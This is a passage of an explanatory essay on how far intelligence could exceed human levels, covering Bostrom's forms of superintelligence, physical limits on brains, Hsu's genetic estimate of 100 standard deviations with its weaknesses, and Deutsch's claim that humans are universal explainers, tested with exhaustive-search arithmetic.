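Adding more minds has a similar limit. If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence and any number of workers can share the rest, a thousand workers finish about 9.9 times as fast as one, and a million finish just under ten times as fast. Large groups are therefore more useful for work that divides easily, such as a census, than for writing a novel.

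Quality is harder to define. Bostrom compares it to the difference between people and other animals, which isn't just a difference in speed if Yudkowsky is right about chimpanzees and linear algebra. Bostrom also thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, since a fast enough mind or a big enough group could do the research needed to design a better mind. If he is right, the forms differ more in what they can do directly than in what they could eventually achieve.

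### Skulls, signals and energy

Bostrom's case for room above us rests partly on hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 metres a second, while light travels at 300 million. If one part of a mind has to send a signal to another and get a reply within ten milliseconds, the two can be at most 60 centimetres apart with nerve fibres, or 1,500 kilometres apart with light. Human brain size is also limited by the skull, which has to fit through the birth canal, and machines don't have that limit.

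These ratios show that speed and size are easier to increase in a machine than in a brain. They don't mean that a machine will think ten million times as fast as we do, because a processor cycle does far less than a neuron firing.

Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* explains why brains are hard to improve. Larger brains need longer connections, which take longer to carry signals. Thicker nerve fibres are faster, but doubling the width of a fibre doubles the energy it uses and makes its signals only about 40% faster. If a brain became twice as long in every direction, its signals would have to travel twice as fast to cross it in the same time. Its fibres would then have to be four times as thick as well as twice as long, so each would use about eight times as much energy.

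Smaller parts are also noisier. A nerve fibre carries a signal by opening tiny protein gates, and heat sometimes shakes a gate open by accident. In a thick fibre one open gate has little effect, but in a very thin one it can set off a false signal. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, calculated with colleagues that fibres become too noisy to use at about 150 to 200 nanometres across. The thinnest fibres in the brain probably already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than a hundred. Laughlin concludes that the cortex is working close to the physical limit. The biologist Gerhard Roth finds that the circuits for tasks such as vision and smell have the same basic arrangement in bees, octopuses, crows and mammals, which may mean that evolution has little left to improve there.

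People who doubt that there is much headroom use facts like these to argue that the brain is already about as efficient as it can be. That may be true of a brain made of neurons, and it is a good reason not to expect evolution to produce people with ten times our ability. It limits machines much less, because they can make up for lower efficiency by using more power. A brain runs on about 20 watts. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains, so even if its computers needed a thousand times as much energy as a brain for the same work, it would have enough power for the work of 5,000 people. Engineers would still have to work out how to make the computers do that work.

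### A hundred standard deviations

The physicist Stephen Hsu thinks even minds made of neurons could be far more intelligent than ours. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), he estimates that a person with all the favourable versions of the genes affecting intelligence could be about 100 standard deviations above average. That would be an IQ of 1,600 on the usual scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points. He puts von Neumann about six standard deviations above average.

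The calculation goes as follows:

1. About 10,000 places in the genome affect intelligence, and each has a favourable and an unfavourable version.
2. Each favourable version adds the same small amount, whatever the others are.
3. If the two versions are equally common, the average person has 5,000 favourable ones.
4. The standard deviation of this number is √(10,000 × ½ × ½), or 50.
5. Someone with all 10,000 has 5,000 more than average, and 5,000/50 is 100 standard deviations.

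Random mating would practically never produce such a person. The chance of getting all 10,000 is one in 2 to the power 10,000, and only about 100 billion people have ever lived. We would expect the top person in a group that size to be about 6.7 standard deviations above average. So the absence of anyone ten times as clever as von Neumann is only weak evidence about whether Hsu is right.

Hsu supports the idea with examples from farming. After more than 100 generations of breeding maize for high or low oil content, the two strains differed by about 32 times the standard deviation of the original population. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, and farm chickens lay almost one a day.

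These examples show that selection can take a trait far outside its old range, but the figure of 100 depends on every step of the calculation. The 10,000 is uncertain because Hsu estimated it from a signal smaller than the noise in his data. The frequency of the unfavourable versions matters too. In a simplified model elsewhere in the same notes, Hsu sets it at 10%. The average person then has only 1,000 of them, with a standard deviation of 30, so removing them all would gain about 33 standard deviations.

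The gain is also smaller if some genes matter more than others. Suppose the two versions are equally common again, but 100 of the 10,000 places have ten times the effect of the rest. The best possible person is then about 77 standard deviations above average instead of 100. Equal effects give the highest possible figure when the versions are equally common.

The largest doubt concerns the second step. Effects seem to add up fairly well among existing people, who mostly fall within three standard deviations of the average. A bend too slight to notice there could be enormous further out. Suppose that someone whose genes should put them x standard deviations above average is really only

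x − 0.01x²

above it. At three standard deviations the formula gives 2.91, and few studies could tell that from 3. It reaches its highest value, 25, when x is 50. At 100 it gives zero, so the person with every favourable gene would be exactly average.

Extrapolating in a straight line can give absurd results, as height shows. Hsu's method gave about as many genetic differences per standard deviation for height as for intelligence. A standard deviation of adult height is roughly seven centimetres, so the same reasoning would allow a person 100 standard deviations, or seven metres, taller than average, whose bones would break. Intelligence may not reach a limit as soon as height does, but the energy and wiring problems are reasons to expect one somewhere.

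We also don't know what a hundred standard deviations of intelligence would mean. An IQ is a comparison with other people, and beyond about seven standard deviations there is nobody left to compare with. The general factor of intelligence may not extend that far either. Hsu's argument still supports the more modest claim that, if even a tenth of the estimate is right, existing human genetic variants could produce someone cleverer than anyone who has lived.

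### Can people understand everything?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no mind could be beyond us in the way that we are beyond chimpanzees. He calls people "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. His argument is roughly this:

1. Human brains are universal computers, as Hassabis also argued.
2. Creating and understanding explanations are computations.
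3. So a person with enough time and memory could understand anything that a machine could.
4. So a machine could surpass us only in speed and memory, and we could use computers to add those to ourselves.

The second step is plausible, but the third needs more support than the argument gives it. A person could carry out every step of a program without understanding what it does, as Yudkowsky's example of simulating von Neumann by hand shows. Deutsch would presumably answer that the person could also learn to run the understanding itself, as part of their own thinking. People disagree about whether every healthy adult could do this.

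Even if he is right, universality assumes unlimited time, which, as Kelly objected, no real mind has. Suppose a puzzle has n yes-or-no choices, only one of the 2ⁿ combinations works, and the only known method is to try them all. Someone who checked one combination every second for 80 years would get through about 2.5 billion, enough for 31 choices. With 60 choices they would need about 37 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. A machine that checked a billion combinations a second would need about 37 years.

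The person and the machine can both solve the puzzle in Deutsch's sense, but the person would never live to finish it. An outside observer would see one mind that solves such puzzles and another that doesn't, even though they differ only in speed. Ten billion people could finish in under four years by sharing out the combinations, because this job splits perfectly into parts. They would have no such advantage if each step depended on the one before.

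The same arithmetic limits the machine. A billion is about 2 to the power 30, so a machine a billion times as fast can handle only 30 more choices. A puzzle with 100 choices would take it about 40 trillion years. As with the weather, an enormous advantage in resources extends the limit by only a small, fixed amount.

A better method would help far more. If somebody found a way to solve the puzzle in n² steps, a person could do the one with 100 choices in 10,000 seconds, less than three hours, while the fast machine would never finish without the method. Deutsch can fairly say that a person could understand this method once they had it, but someone has to find it first. If finding it would take one mind an afternoon and another ten thousand years, the second won't live long enough to find it and can only learn it from somebody else.
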